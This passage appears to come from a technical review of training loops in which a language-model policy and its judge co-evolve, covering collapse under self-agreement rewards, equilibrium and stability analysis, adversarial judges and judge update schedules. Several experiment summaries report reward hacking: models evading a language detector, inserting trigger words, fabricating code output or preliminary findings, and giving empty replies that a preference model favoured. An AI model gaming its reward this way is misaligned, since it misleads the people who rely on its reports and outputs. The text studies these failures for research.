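In Python, the filter prevented collapse under every reward tested. Without it, training always collapsed, but for different reasons under the agreement and correctness rewards. With agreement, the solver learned to give consistent answers regardless of the real output. After about 200 steps, the reward was close to 1 and accuracy was close to zero. Once all 16 answers agreed, the learning signal also vanished. With correctness, the training data filled with programs whose output could change from one run to the next, so the solver could no longer learn anything useful from the reward.

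Basing the problem-writing reward on real outputs made a solver trained on its own agreement collapse faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that cleaner problems made it easier for the solver to agree with itself, but this rests on a comparison of two runs.

The researchers also let through a share of the rejected programs, using agreement as the solver's reward. With a 5% leak, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed (67.4% to 66.8%). Test accuracy then fell from 65.1% with a 20% leak to 0.4% with a 40% leak. An average over several kinds of test hid this collapse on the main task, because at 40% it was still slightly above its starting value. When the researchers introduced the 5% leak only after 150 steps, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, against 69% with the strict filter. Oddly, this later leak did more damage than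 one present from the start, though variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

In the artificial language, a solver rewarded for correctness stayed near its starting accuracy even without the filter, because the language already rules out problems with more than one possible result. The claim that no reward works without the filter therefore doesn't hold there. The solver didn't clearly improve either, since any change was within the margin of error, which is about 8 points for a test of 150 problems.

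A filter for valid problems does not always prevent collapse either. Training with majority voting collapsed in the earlier experiments even though the mathematics problems had known answers, and so already met the standard that Pu and colleagues' filter enforces. The self-play runs may have avoided collapse because they lasted at most 700 steps, or because the model eventually trained mostly on old problems. Late in training with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the model's new proposals entered the data. If the resulting set was small enough, it may have protected accuracy, as small sets did for Shafayat and He.

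The filter also supplies outside evidence, because running a program confirms that a correct answer exists, although it doesn't show whether the answer from a solver rewarded for agreement is correct. Many tasks have no comparable test. *SeRL* (2025), another system that writes its own problems and rewards majority answers, filters by difficulty instead, removing problems on which all answers count as correct or all as incorrect. The remaining problems still provide a learning signal, but this filter can't show whether the majority is right.

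## Which equilibria the coupled loop has and which are stable

An equilibrium, or fixed point, is a state that another round of training leaves unchanged. If the judge changes along with the policy, the state includes both. For example, when a model trains on agreement among its own answers, always answering 418 and always answering 408 are both equilibria, because once all the answers agree there is nothing left to learn from. An equilibrium is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which training reaches it, so in a loop with several stable equilibria, the starting state determines the outcome. A loop may also cycle without settling, as can happen when the judge is trained against the policy.

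### A fixed judge with random errors

In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of GRPO, the share p of wrong answers to a prompt has equilibria at p = 0 and p = 1. The equilibrium at p = 0 is stable when the judge's discrimination J is positive, and the one at p = 1 is stable when J is negative. When J = 0, every value of p is an equilibrium, and a disturbance to p neither grows nor dies out.

The size of J affects only the speed of training. With J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. The table gives the results of Rad and colleagues' Python experiment, in which the untrained model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

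| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The runs were too short to show that all judges with a positive J lead to the same final accuracy, and Rad and colleagues leave that open.

A KL penalty moves the equilibrium away from 0 and 1. If p₀ is the reference model's share of wrong answers, training now rests where

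log odds of p − log odds of p₀ = −k × (J/standard deviation) × p(1 − p),

with k the learning rate divided by the strength of the penalty. Take the judge from the earlier table of 100 answers, which has a J of 0.6, and let k be 20. A policy that starts with 40% wrong answers then settles at about 7%.

Rad and colleagues state that this equilibrium is unique, but their equation can have more than one on very hard problems. If the reference model is wrong 99% of the time, the same judge and penalty give two stable equilibria, at about 29% and 98.6% wrong answers. The loop takes a policy to 29% only if the policy starts with fewer than 88% wrong answers. A policy that starts from the reference model therefore settles at 98.6%, even though J is clearly positive.

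### A fixed judge whose errors can be learned

Random errors are the easy case, because the policy can't learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave a judge systematic errors instead. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums with several decimal numbers. With a perfect judge, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Systematic rejections of correct answers only delayed learning, even when the judge rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated words that caused errors in the language detector.

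Systematic acceptances did more harm. When the judge also accepted wrong answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so accuracy stopped improving. Training had reached the J = 0 case by itself, from an initially informative judge.

In another test, the judge accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and then made up the code's output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

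This collapse doesn't fit the simple rule about the sign of J. The judge still accepted every correct answer, so J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not be negative. Rad and colleagues' own model may explain the collapse. In that model, the answer that starts out most common crowds out others that earn the same reward, so if the judge accepts a common kind of wrong answer, that kind can displace the correct one. In Egashira and colleagues' tests with three-word trigger phrases, those that caused collapse were also common at the start and tended to appear in wrong answers.

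The judge's initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. A judge that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer had a lower initial false-positive rate than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse result. In the runs that had levelled off, using a perfect judge for one step in ten restored most of the progress. In the "python" run, accuracy still collapsed at that rate, and preventing this took a perfect judge on every second step.

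### Fixed preferences over many rounds

A judge with constant preferences can also remove all but its favourite outputs. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which a model generates K candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The probability of picking an output is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. They prove that each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

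((K − 1)/K) × variance of exp(r) / highest exp(r).

The average reward stops rising only when its variance is zero, meaning all remaining outputs have the same reward. The loop converges to the initial model's distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward.

With a very large number of candidates, t rounds have the same effect as one round of fully optimised RLHF with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. Even a small bias in the judge therefore adds up. If the judge gives one of two equally good answers an extra 0.1 points, the odds favouring that answer grow by a factor of about 148 over 50 rounds.

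Here the judge determines which output wins. The starting policy affects only which outputs are possible and what happens when several tie for the highest reward.

### When the judge drifts towards the policy

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the preferences change too. The "judge" is the taste of a platform's users, which drifts towards whatever the generative model shows them. It isn't a trained reward model, and no output counts as correct or wrong.

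A vector φ(x) of length 1 describes the features of each output x. Another vector, w, describes what users currently like, and an output's reward is the inner product of the two. Each round has two updates:

p_next(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p(x) × H(x)

w_next = (1 − β) × w + β × (average features under p_next).

In these equations, η is the share of training data that comes from the model's own selected outputs, not the learning rate. The rest is reference data with a fixed distribution p_ref. H(x) is output x's share of the users' picks divided by its share of the model's outputs. When users choose among many candidates, H(x) equals exp(τ × reward) divided by the average of that quantity, where τ measures how strongly users favor higher-reward outputs. β is now the speed at which preferences drift, not the strength of a KL penalty.

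Without reference data (η = 1), every output has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that output and users like exactly that output's features. Wei and colleagues prove that each of these equilibria is stable as long as no other output has the same features. If one output has a large enough lead at the start, the model eventually produces only that output, a result they call "winner lock-in".

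The proof requires a large lead. If all features are orthogonal, τ = 1 and there are many candidates, the output must start with more than 87.5% of the total, and preferences must already be close to its features. The proof covers only part of the basin, and the full basin can be much bigger.

If two outputs have the same features, users can't tell them apart, so nothing in the loop restores the balance between them when it shifts. The same would be true of a judge that can't distinguish a correct derivation from a convincing wrong one.

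### Two outputs, followed round by round

The next example is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose there are two outputs, A and B, with orthogonal features, many candidates and τ = 1. The policy produces A 60% of the time, and the judge starts out neutral. Let v be the judge's reward for A minus its reward for B. Each round adds τv to the log odds of A, and then the judge moves:

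v_next = (1 − β) × v + β × (share of A − share of B).

| Share of A after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neutral judge | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Drifting judge, β = 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.664 | 0.717 | 0.849 | 0.952 |
| Drifting judge, β = 0.05 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.607 | 0.614 | 0.635 | 0.665 |

In round 1 the judge is still neutral, so the policy doesn't change, but the judge picks up a slight preference for A from the policy's outputs. From then on, the judge and the policy reinforce each other's preference for A. If the judge drifts a tenth as fast, the result is the same, but A passes 95% in round 20 instead of round 8. If the policy had started with 60% B, B would have become dominant instead.

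### How much reference data prevents lock-in

Now add reference data in which A and B are equally common. An even split with a neutral judge is then an equilibrium, and a linear approximation shows when it is stable. If the share of A is 0.5 + e, with e small, then

e_next = η × (e + τv/4)

v_next = (1 − β) × v + 2β × e_next.

The boundary of stability is where a small disturbance neither grows nor shrinks. There v must equal 2e, and putting this into the first equation gives η × (1 + τ/2) = 1. The even split is therefore stable only if

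η < 1/(1 + τ/2),

which is 2/3 at τ = 1. At least a third of the training data must come from outside the loop. The drift rate β drops out, because the judge ends up at v = 2e however slowly it gets there.

When half the data comes from outside, the 60/40 policy returns to an even split. Disturbances eventually shrink by about 18% per round at β = 0.5 but only about 2% at β = 0.05, so a slow judge also slows recovery. When only one fifth comes from outside, the even split is unstable and the loop settles near 81/19 or 19/81, depending on which output had the early lead. In this model, slowing the judge delays lock-in, and only enough outside data prevents it.

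An even split can be stable without being the only stable equilibrium. With ten outputs instead of two, the limit on η for a stable even split is 1/(1 + τ/10), which is again 2/3 at τ = 5. But at η = 0.5 there are also stable equilibria where one output makes up about half of the total. A loop that returns to the even split in tests with small disturbances could therefore still settle at one of these other equilibria after a large one.

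Wei and colleagues prove a condition that rules this out. The loop has exactly one equilibrium, and converges to it from every starting state, if

η × (L₁ + 2L₂) < 1,

where L₁ = 2exp(2τ)(2 + exp(2τ)) limits how strongly a change in the policy affects its next version, and L₂ = 2τ exp(4τ) does the same for a change in the judge. At τ = 1 this requires η to be below about 0.003, or more than 99.7% reference data. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since in the two-output example one third is enough.

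In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025), Zhao, Fu and Pham prove a milder condition for preferences that vary between users but stay fixed on average. The equilibrium is unique if the share of reference data exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is half for two candidates and three quarters for four. They also show that without reference data, a tiny change in the rewards can completely change the outcome. This can happen when two outputs are tied for the highest reward, because the slightest advantage for one eventually eliminates the other.

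### What the image experiments tested

Wei and colleagues ran the loop for 20 rounds with an image generator and CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object. They simulated the users with the equations above, setting τ to 5 and β to 0.01. Without reference data, an initial preference for airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95%, while an initial preference for cats made cats dominant instead. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to even under either initial preference.

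These runs are weak evidence about the effect of drifting preferences. At β = 0.01, more than 80% of the initial preference vector remains after 20 rounds. Users who initially wanted airplanes kept wanting them, so a fixed judge would have produced much the same lock-in. A run with neutral preferences and a slightly uneven policy would have been a better test.

The runs with reference data have a similar limitation. Even if users had picked only airplanes, airplanes would have made up only 19% of the training data, with 10 points from the picks and 9 from the reference set. The proof doesn't cover these runs either, because at τ = 5 it requires η to be below about one in ten billion.

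The mix of classes in the reference data also matters. Wei and colleagues tried to keep four classes that are expensive to collect at 8% or more of the output. When an evenly balanced reference set made up half of the data, these classes stayed between 5.9% and 7.7%. A set weighted towards them kept each above 8% while making up only a third of the data, but raised the total cost by about 7%.

Reference data offer less protection if someone manipulates the judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) mixed real images into a loop with maliciously chosen outputs and found that a limited number of real images could not counter the manipulation.

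### What carries over to a trained judge

The drift equation describes a trained judge only if the policy's outputs shift the judge's scores in favour of answers the policy already produces. This could happen when the judge trains on its own labels, or when it shares the policy's weights and gives familiar text higher scores. Real judges can also change in ways unrelated to how common an answer is, and their scores need not be a linear function of fixed features.

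A judge retrained on outside labels has a second force acting on it. To see the effect, return to the two-output example without reference data, and suppose that B is correct and A is wrong. The judge now has positive discrimination when v is negative. Let outside labels that favour B by one point determine 20% of what the judge moves towards, so that its target is

0.8 × (share of A − share of B) − 0.2.

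If the judge starts out neutral, the boundary between the two basins is now at 62.5% A. The policy that starts at 60% A ends up producing only B, while one that starts at 65% still locks in on A, the wrong answer. If outside labels make up more than half of the target, locking in on A is no longer stable.

When the judge changes during training, the initial sign of J no longer determines the outcome. In this example J starts at zero and can become positive or negative. In Zhou's self-play experiment it started out positive and fell almost to zero. J therefore has to be measured again during training, on the policy's current answers.

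An equilibrium also doesn't have to be the best state available to the policy. The equilibria here are the points where ordinary updates stop, whereas Gauthier and colleagues' leader–follower optimum accounts for how the judge responds.

### Does self-rewarding converge to correct answers?

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for self-rewarding models. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the current model assigns to it. They show that the influence of the starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

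With this reward and a KL penalty of strength 1, a fully optimised round squares each answer's probability and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 initially favours the wrong answer, 418.

| After round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 418 | 50% | 60% | 71% | 86% | 97% |
| 408 (correct) | 40% | 38% | 29% | 14% | 3% |
| 398 | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
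| 1/probability of the top answer | 2.00 | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 1.03 |

The last row shows κ, the quantity the theory tracks, averaged over prompts. It falls towards 1 as the model becomes more certain, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the model becoming more stable and consistent. In the example, the model becomes consistent while its accuracy drops from 40% to 3%.

The theorem limits how often the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that share of prompts is at most

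(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

where n is the number of examples per round, T the number of rounds and κ₀ the starting value of κ. The constant γ is the smallest gap in log probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The constant c is the lowest probability that any top answer has, on any prompt and in any round. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows.

This bound does not depend on whether answers are correct. In the paper's words, the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The effect of the model's initial uncertainty fades, but which answer it becomes certain of still depends on the starting model, as in the two-output example. The single-problem runs by He and colleagues are consistent with this, since the most likely answer rarely switched between right and wrong.

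The exponential decay also matters little, because extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Since c covers every round, including the initial model, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, so the term that decays is never larger than the term that remains. A model that starts out very uncertain has a small c, which keeps the remaining term large however long training lasts.

So the theorem shows that the model converges to consistent answers. This would imply correctness if the top answer were already correct on most prompts, or if training on some problems reliably corrected the answers to others, but the analysis establishes neither condition. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that is prompted to grade answers, as Yuan and colleagues' was, because such a grade can differ from the probability the model assigns to the answer.

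In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) compare the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer (the solver's uncertainty) with its uncertainty about the best of several answers, chosen partly by its own scores (the verifier's uncertainty). They assume that the gap between the two drives improvement in both. Both uncertainties then approach their limits exponentially, but unlike in the previous theory, those limits depend on the starting values.

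Suppose the solver's uncertainty falls twice as fast as the verifier's, and improvement stops when the two are equal. If they start at 1.0 and 0.8, they meet at 0.6. Any pair of equal values is an equilibrium, so after a disturbance the loop settles at a new equilibrium and doesn't return to the old one. This would explain why, in their theory and experiments, a limited amount of external data had about the same effect whenever they added it.

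However, the equations imply that a solver that starts out worse can end up better. If the solver starts at 1.1 instead, with the same verifier, the two meet at 0.5. Sun and colleagues fitted the equations to training curves rather than deriving them from how the networks learn, and this odd result is a reason not to rely on them far from the data. Like the guarantee for self-rewarding, the equations also track the model's confidence in its own answers, which can rise whether or not the answers are correct.

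## Judges trained to oppose the policy

When a judge learns from the policy's own verdicts, both can settle on the same wrong answer. Training can instead reward the judge for distinguishing the policy's answers from real examples.

Take a policy that answers "What is 17 × 24?" with 418 in 60% of cases, the correct 408 in 30% and 398 in 10%. A judge trained to agree with past majority verdicts would keep reinforcing 418. An opposing judge sees equal numbers of policy answers and reference answers, all of them 408, and estimates the probability that a given answer is a reference. Its best estimate is

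D(y) = r(y)/(r(y) + π(y)),

where r(y) and π(y) are the answer's shares among the references and the policy's answers. This gives 408 a score of 0.77 and the other two answers zero, so the policy moves towards 408. Once it always answers 408, the score is 0.5 and the judge can only guess. The score of a correct answer thus falls as the policy improves, which makes the judge's score a poor measure of progress here too.

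The same pressure acts on biases. If a keyword appears in 19% of the references but 90% of the policy's answers, the judge gives answers with the keyword a score of 0.17 and answers without it a score of 0.89. But if the policy then drops the keyword entirely, the next judge will score answers with it higher, and the policy may alternate between overusing the keyword and avoiding it.

### Why simultaneous updates spiral outward

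This kind of training comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, a generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. GAN training was often unstable, and a game with two numbers shows one reason.

Place all real examples at 0 and the policy's output at x. The judge rates how suspicious an output looks with the score xy, where y is the judge's only weight. The judge changes y to raise the score, and the policy changes x to lower it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the policy matches the real examples and the judge has nothing to detect. If both update at once with learning rate η, then

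x_next = x − ηy and y_next = y + ηx.

The table starts at x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.5. Its last two columns add a penalty, explained below.

| Step | x, y | Distance from equilibrium | x, y with penalty | Distance with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1.12 | 1, 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75, 1 | 1.25 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.25, 1.375 | 1.40 | 0.375, 0.75 | 0.84 |

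Without the penalty, each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), because each player responds to where the other was before the update. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it.

In 2017, Heusel and colleagues proved that GAN training can converge if the discriminator learns faster than the generator. The theorem needs smooth gradients, bounded weights and learning rates that shrink over time, with the generator's shrinking faster. It also assumes that the discriminator would settle at a stable optimum if the generator were held fixed, and that the generator would settle if the discriminator were always at its optimum. Training then reaches a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change. The xy game violates the assumption about the discriminator, because y grows forever when x is held at 1. With learning rates a for the policy and b for the judge,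 the spiral still grows by a factor of √(1 + ab) per step, so separate rates alone don't make it converge.

A gradient penalty gives the judge an optimum by penalizing scores that change steeply from one output to the next. In this game the steepness is y, so a penalty of cy²/2 changes the judge's update to y_next = y + b(x − cy). The table uses c = 1, and the path turns inward at the second step. As long as the judge's learning rate is not too large, the game converges when c is greater than the policy's learning rate, a. Once the judge has an optimum, separate learning rates can therefore help. For example, c = 0.4 is too weak when both rates are 0.5, but strong enough if the policy's rate drops to 0.1.

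Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin proved in 2018 that such penalties make GAN training converge when it starts close to the equilibrium, the learning rates are small and the generator can reproduce the real data exactly. Text adds a further difficulty because it consists of discrete tokens. A judge's score therefore has a gradient with respect to the model's internal representation of an answer, but not with respect to the answer itself.

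### Learning from reference answers

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) applies the idea to language models that reason before they answer. In its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the judge receives a question and one answer, without the reasoning, and outputs the probability that the answer is a reference. That probability is the policy's reward under GRPO. Meanwhile, the judge trains on the policy's latest answers and the matching references.

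Three of the tasks have answers that a program can check, so the researchers could compare RAL with training on exact rewards. The policy had to multiply four-digit numbers, write Python code that reaches a target number from given integers (Countdown), or convert a text description of a molecule into its chemical formula. The Countdown figures are average rewards, where a well-formed program that fails receives 0.2.

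| Training | Multiplication (0.6B policy) | Countdown (1.7B policy) | Chemical formula (8B policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 93.8% | 0.86 | 67.9% |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 86.1% | 0.72 | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% (4B) | 0.88 (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |
| Supervised training on the references | 0.5% | 0.45 | 94.5% |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched exact rewards on the first two tasks and beat them on the third. Bou and colleagues suggest that graded scores explain the result on formulas. When all the answers to a prompt are wrong, an exact reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but the judge can still score a nearly correct answer higher than one that is far off. Plain imitation of the references did even better than RAL on formulas.

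The comparison favours RAL in some ways. Its runs lasted longer than the baseline runs, and every figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out questions, which can't be identified without an answer key. Besides examples, the judge had Countdown instructions that stated the rules for a valid solution, and a program had already removed the invalid references.

The researchers tested open-ended writing by asking an 8-billion-parameter policy for a plausible research abstract without naming a field. All the references were biomedical. Against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With RAL, almost all abstracts became biomedical, and diversity fell at first but then recovered. The fixed judge had been told the field but had never trained on the references, so the experiment doesn't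 separate the effect of opposition from the effect of exposure to more real data.

### Swings in the fooling rate

The hardest task was to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge had 235 billion. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. The fooling rate is how often they picked the real one, so guessing would give a rate of about 50%.

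| Writer | Fooling rate, five language models | Fooling rate, biomedical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% | 55% |
| Policy before training | at most 4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |

The margin of error for RAL's human result is 9 points, so RAL's advantage over the untrained policy is less certain than its advantage over the other models.

The fooling rate repeatedly dropped and recovered during training. The training judge's accuracy on current abstracts also rose and fell, as new features fooled it for a while and then stopped working. Its accuracy on older abstracts stayed high, which suggests that the policy was finding new ways to fool the judge instead of cycling through old ones.

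Bou and colleagues used several measures to steady the training:

- **An update gate.** The judge skips updates, up to 50 in a row, while its average accuracy is above 75%. Otherwise it could become so strong that it scores every policy answer near zero. GRPO would then magnify tiny differences between scores, even if they were only noise.
- **A replay buffer.** A third of the judge's training examples come from the policy's past answers and their references, so that old tricks don't work again.
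- **A slow copy.** A moving average of the judge's own past weights computes the rewards.

The paper reports no runs that remove these measures one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

A high fooling rate is also weak evidence that the policy's text is true. Real grant abstracts often cite preliminary findings, and the trained policy learned to do the same. In one example that fooled all five language models, it described a treatment that had worked in mice. The policy had only the title, so it had invented the experiment. The judge could not check such claims, and its training favored rewarding them because real abstracts often contain them.

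### Why the judge has to be large

Small judges fell behind on all three checkable tasks, and on Countdown some runs stalled or got worse. A judge that can recognise only length or formatting provides no useful training signal once the policy has matched those features, whereas a stronger judge can still detect differences that require understanding the task.

Wang (2026) reports a similar problem in *TraceForge*, where a generator writes reasoning for a given answer and a critic compares it with real reasoning. A critic smaller than the generator learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from, so Wang switched to a critic at least as large as the generator.

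Wang also stopped the critic's initial training early, once it gave real reasoning a probability at least 0.2 higher than generated reasoning. Over five rounds of joint training, a separate language model's average rating of how genuine the generated reasoning looked rose from 0.54 to 0.68, then stopped improving. Real reasoning scored 0.66, so the gains may have ended because this measure could not show further improvement. Wang gives no figures for the small critic, so that account is a useful warning but weak evidence about how large a critic must be.

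### Keeping scores comparable when the judge changes

Training a judge to oppose the policy makes pass rates hard to compare over time. If one policy passed 80% of the time under last week's judge and another passes 60% under a stricter one, the numbers don't show which policy is better. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that improves agents by editing their code and prompts, without changing the weights of the underlying language models. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

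The search builds a growing archive of agents, some of which do a task (writing papers, for example) while others evaluate the results. It proceeds in epochs:

1. One evaluator stays fixed for the whole epoch and scores every task agent.
2. Challengers take a separate test on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human accept or reject decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, a challenger takes over only if it beats the current evaluator on that test.
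4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps scores from tests and human labels, and rescores old work with the new evaluator when the search returns to it.

To allow for luck, the test compares cautious estimates of success rates, each the 5th percentile of the plausible rates given the results so far. An evaluator that got 8 of 10 cases right scores 0.53, and one that got 40 of 50 right scores 0.69.

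Without erasure, old scores outweigh new ones. In a run that omitted it, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement, and replacements eventually stopped.

When a reviewer is replaced, the AI-written papers it accepted go into a pool of past mistakes, and the opposition comes from giving new reviewers credit for rejecting them. A reviewer from a search with a fixed evaluator accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. The reviewer selected with the pool accepted both at about 30%, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, against 88% for the other reviewer. Every accepted AI-written paper counts as a mistake, so equal acceptance rates don't prove that the new reviewer is fair to both.

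Doing well on the fixed test also doesn't guarantee that a judge gives useful verdicts during the search. In a programming experiment by Iacob and colleagues, the system used eight code reviewers in turn. The last accepted 35% of working patches and 21% of faulty ones, a J of only 0.14, and the others accepted nearly everything. The best coding agent appeared before the last reviewer took over. It solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks, only two more than the best agent from a search without a reviewer, so the result is weak evidence that the reviewers helped.

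### An opponent that writes a better answer

The opponent can be a second answering policy instead of a judge, as in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025). The first policy, called the leader, answers a prompt. The second, called the follower, reads that answer and tries to write a better one. A fixed preference model compares the two answers. The leader is trained to maximise the probability that its answer wins, and the follower is trained to minimise it, with a KL penalty on each.

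This order of play helps when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Most people then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every answer loses to another. If both policies choose at the same time, the equilibrium is a mixture of 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. If the leader goes first, the follower can always pick an answer that beats the leader's. The leader therefore chooses A, which still gets 40% of the votes, while B would get 35% and C 25%.

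The follower's best reply depends only on the answer it receives, not on how often the leader gives that answer. Its task therefore stays the same as the leader changes, unlike the task of the retrained judge behind the steering term. The follower also learns faster, so the leader trains against nearly optimal replies. In practice, one model plays both roles, and a factor κ gives the follower's part of the loss more weight.

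With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, κ = 5 worked best for the follower. The preference model rated its answers above the starting model's in 80.6% of comparisons, compared with 78.4% at κ = 1 and 78.3% at κ = 10. The leader's rate fell with each increase in κ, from 76.1% to 71.0%.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 85% in both roles at κ = 1, but it had learned to answer every prompt with a short, empty request for more information. Competition between two policies doesn't correct the judge that picks the winner, and because the preference model favored these replies, neither player had an incentive to change.

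Pásztor and colleagues guarantee convergence only for the average of the policies over the course of training. If training circles the equilibrium, that average can be close to it while the latest policy, which developers would normally use, is still some distance from it. The guarantee also applies only to policies that can set each answer's probability directly, not to the weights of a neural network.

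### What the judge still needs from outside

Training the judge to oppose the policy stops the two from settling on an answer just because they agree on it, but only if the judge also sees real examples. A judge rewarded only for catching the policy could reject everything, which would make its J zero.

The reference examples also limit what the policy can learn. If 10% of the references for 17 × 24 give 418, a policy that always gives the correct answer, 408, is not at equilibrium. The judge scores 408 at 0.47 and 418 at 1, so training pushes the policy towards 418 until it gives that answer 10% of the time.

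Labels or tests add information that examples alone can't provide, because "reference" and "generated" describe an answer's source rather than its correctness. Bou and colleagues also trained policies on the judge's score multiplied by the exact reward, using judges the same size as the policy. This raised the result from 0.72 to 0.85 on Countdown and from 86.1% to 92.5% on multiplication. On formulas, where the small judge already did better than the exact reward, adding the exact reward made almost no difference.

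## Which parts of the judge to update, and how often

A judge can have one part that changes quickly and another that changes slowly. In Bou and colleagues' adversarial training, the judge kept learning from new answers, while a slower-changing moving average of its past weights computed the rewards. Other designs update the whole judge at intervals, make its weights follow the policy's with a lag, or keep the weights fixed and rewrite the grading criteria.

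### One judge update for every ten policy updates

Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, compared update intervals in a setting with only 4,096 possible outputs, each a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight. Every output has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. The policy and the judge are small recurrent networks, and Sarr pretrained the judge to agree partly with true quality. With so few outputs, Sarr could calculate the policy's average quality exactly and compare the judge's ranking of every output with the true ranking.

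When the judge updated after every policy update, true quality rose in the first iteration and barely rose after that. By the third iteration, the policy produced nearly the same output every time. The judge's agreement with true quality fell, but the average score it gave kept rising.

| Condition | Final true quality | Judge's rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judge updated after every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
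| Fixed judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average score of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge periodically reset towards its starting state | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| One judge update per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, with periodic correction | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Continuous correction with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Sarr regards slower updates as the clearest practical improvement, but part of the 0.32-point gain over the first row may come from avoiding bad runs. One of the five baseline runs got stuck at a much lower quality and pulled the average down. Averaging several judges prevented this, but according to Sarr it did not raise the level that good runs reached. If good runs reach about 1.75, avoiding bad runs accounts for roughly half of the gain. Sarr also tried intervals of two, five and ten policy updates and reported only the best result, which came from ten. A longer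 interval might have worked even better, although a judge that never updates did much worse.

The fixed judge's scores correlated better with true quality than the slowly updated judge's did, but training against the fixed judge produced a worse policy. The correlation covers all 4,096 outputs, including the many that a trained policy almost never produces, so it may be a poor measure of how well the judge ranks the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

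Sarr considers the periodic correction practical and the continuous correction an upper bound, but both use true quality. The periodic version trains the judge on correct labels for a random 5% of outputs, about 205 of them. It added only 0.065 points to what slower updates achieved alone. Sarr doesn't say which labels the judge's ordinary updates use. They probably come from inside the loop, because Sarr describes the baseline as self-rewarding and its judge updates as "ungrounded".

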